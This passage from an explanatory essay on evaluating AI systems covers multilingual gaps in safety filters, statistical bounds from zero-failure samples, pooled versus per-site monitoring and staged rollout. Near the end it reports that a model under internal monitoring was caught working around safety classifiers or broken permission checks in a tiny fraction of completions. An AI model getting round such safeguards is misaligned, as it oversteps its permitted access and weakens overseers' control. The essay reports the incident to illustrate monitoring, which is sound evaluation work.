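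Filters that check a model's answers before users see them can have the same weakness. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tests two versions of such a filter on 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages. Across all languages, the multilingual version missed 360 harmful responses (7.5%), compared with 1,531 (about 32%) for the other version. But it still missed 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi, against 4.6% in English. With roughly 280 harmful responses per language, the margin of error in Hindi is about 5 points, so noise cannot explain the difference. A Hindi-language service that relied on the pooled rate would expect about a third as many misses as it would get.

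A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that a model is too weak in a language to help anyone, including someone with bad intentions. In the tool-use experiments, harmless replies included refusals, excuses about language, and answers that made no sense. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes a similar criticism of safety tests that rely on free-form answers. As a model improves in a language it was weak in, harmful answers could therefore become more common unless its safety training improves too. Evaluators need to count refusals and failed answers separately to anticipate this.

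### What clean local cases can show

Suppose a team checks $n$ independent, randomly chosen cases at its own site and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0.

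| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A small sample with no failures can't rule out a substantial failure rate. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers in English to 25 harmful requests that came with some context, but its true rate of unsafe answers to such requests in English could still be as high as 11%. In Yoruba, another model labelled six of the 25 answers unsafe (24%, with an interval from 9% to 45%), but no Yoruba speaker checked those six.

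The bound also depends on how the team collects and judges its cases. If 300 photographs come in bursts of ten with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If reviewers miss a fifth of failures, the bound from 300 clean cases is 1.25%. One failure among 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. The bound is invalid if the team discards a sample with a failure and keeps drawing new ones until it gets a clean one.

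A pooled score looks far more precise than a score from one site. If a model is tested on 300 cases from each of 100 sites and fails on 300 of the 30,000, its pooled failure rate is 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.1 points. But all 300 failures could come from one site, where the model would be wrong every time. A buyer at that site could find the problem by testing 300 local cases, which takes a hundredth of the labels, and the first few would probably be enough.

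Pooled results and local tests work best together. Suppose site failure rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. About a quarter of sites then have a failure rate above 1%, and one in 20 has a rate above 5%. For a new site drawn from the same population, about 95 local cases without a failure are enough for a 95% probability that its rate is below 1%. Without the pooled data, the team would need about 300. The team can use the smaller number only if someone has published how much failure rates vary between sites, because the average alone does not determine how many local cases are needed. The new site must also resemble those in the pool, so a team with high stakes should label all 300 cases.

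### Going live in stages

Local checks are easiest before anyone depends on the model. A site can start by running it silently, as the nine hospitals did with the sepsis model. Once the sample gives enough evidence that the model is within the agreed limit, staff can start using its answers while still checking every one. If that goes well, they can check only a random sample for as long as the model is in use.

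The size of that sample determines how likely the team is to notice a rise in failures. With 25 random cases a month, the team has a 93% chance of seeing at least one failure in the month after a site's failure rate rises to 10%, but only a 40% chance if the rate rises to 2%. Sites where mistakes do more harm need larger samples and a stricter limit.

The team also has to keep the results separate by site. If 48 equally busy cameras each have a failure rate of 1% and one camera's rate jumps to 20%, the pooled rate rises only to 1.4%. Someone watching a single chart for the whole reserve would probably attribute that increase to chance.

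Anthropic's September 2026 release is a documented example of staged access and monitoring, although the stages depend on the user rather than the site. The company released one model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, with safeguards that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. While its own staff were using the model, Anthropic monitored its behaviour and caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A test of 300 random cases would miss a behaviour that rare 97% of the time. Bounding the rate at 0.01% would take 30,000 clean cases, which is more than a test before release can cover but feasible with monitoring.

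Test results that found no problem at a site also go out of date, because seasons change what a camera records and hospitals replace their scanners. Updating the model can also lower accuracy at a site, as local updates often did at StreamTrap's cameras. Before switching to a new version, a site should therefore run it alongside the old one on the same cases, without acting on its output, even if the new version has the better pooled score.
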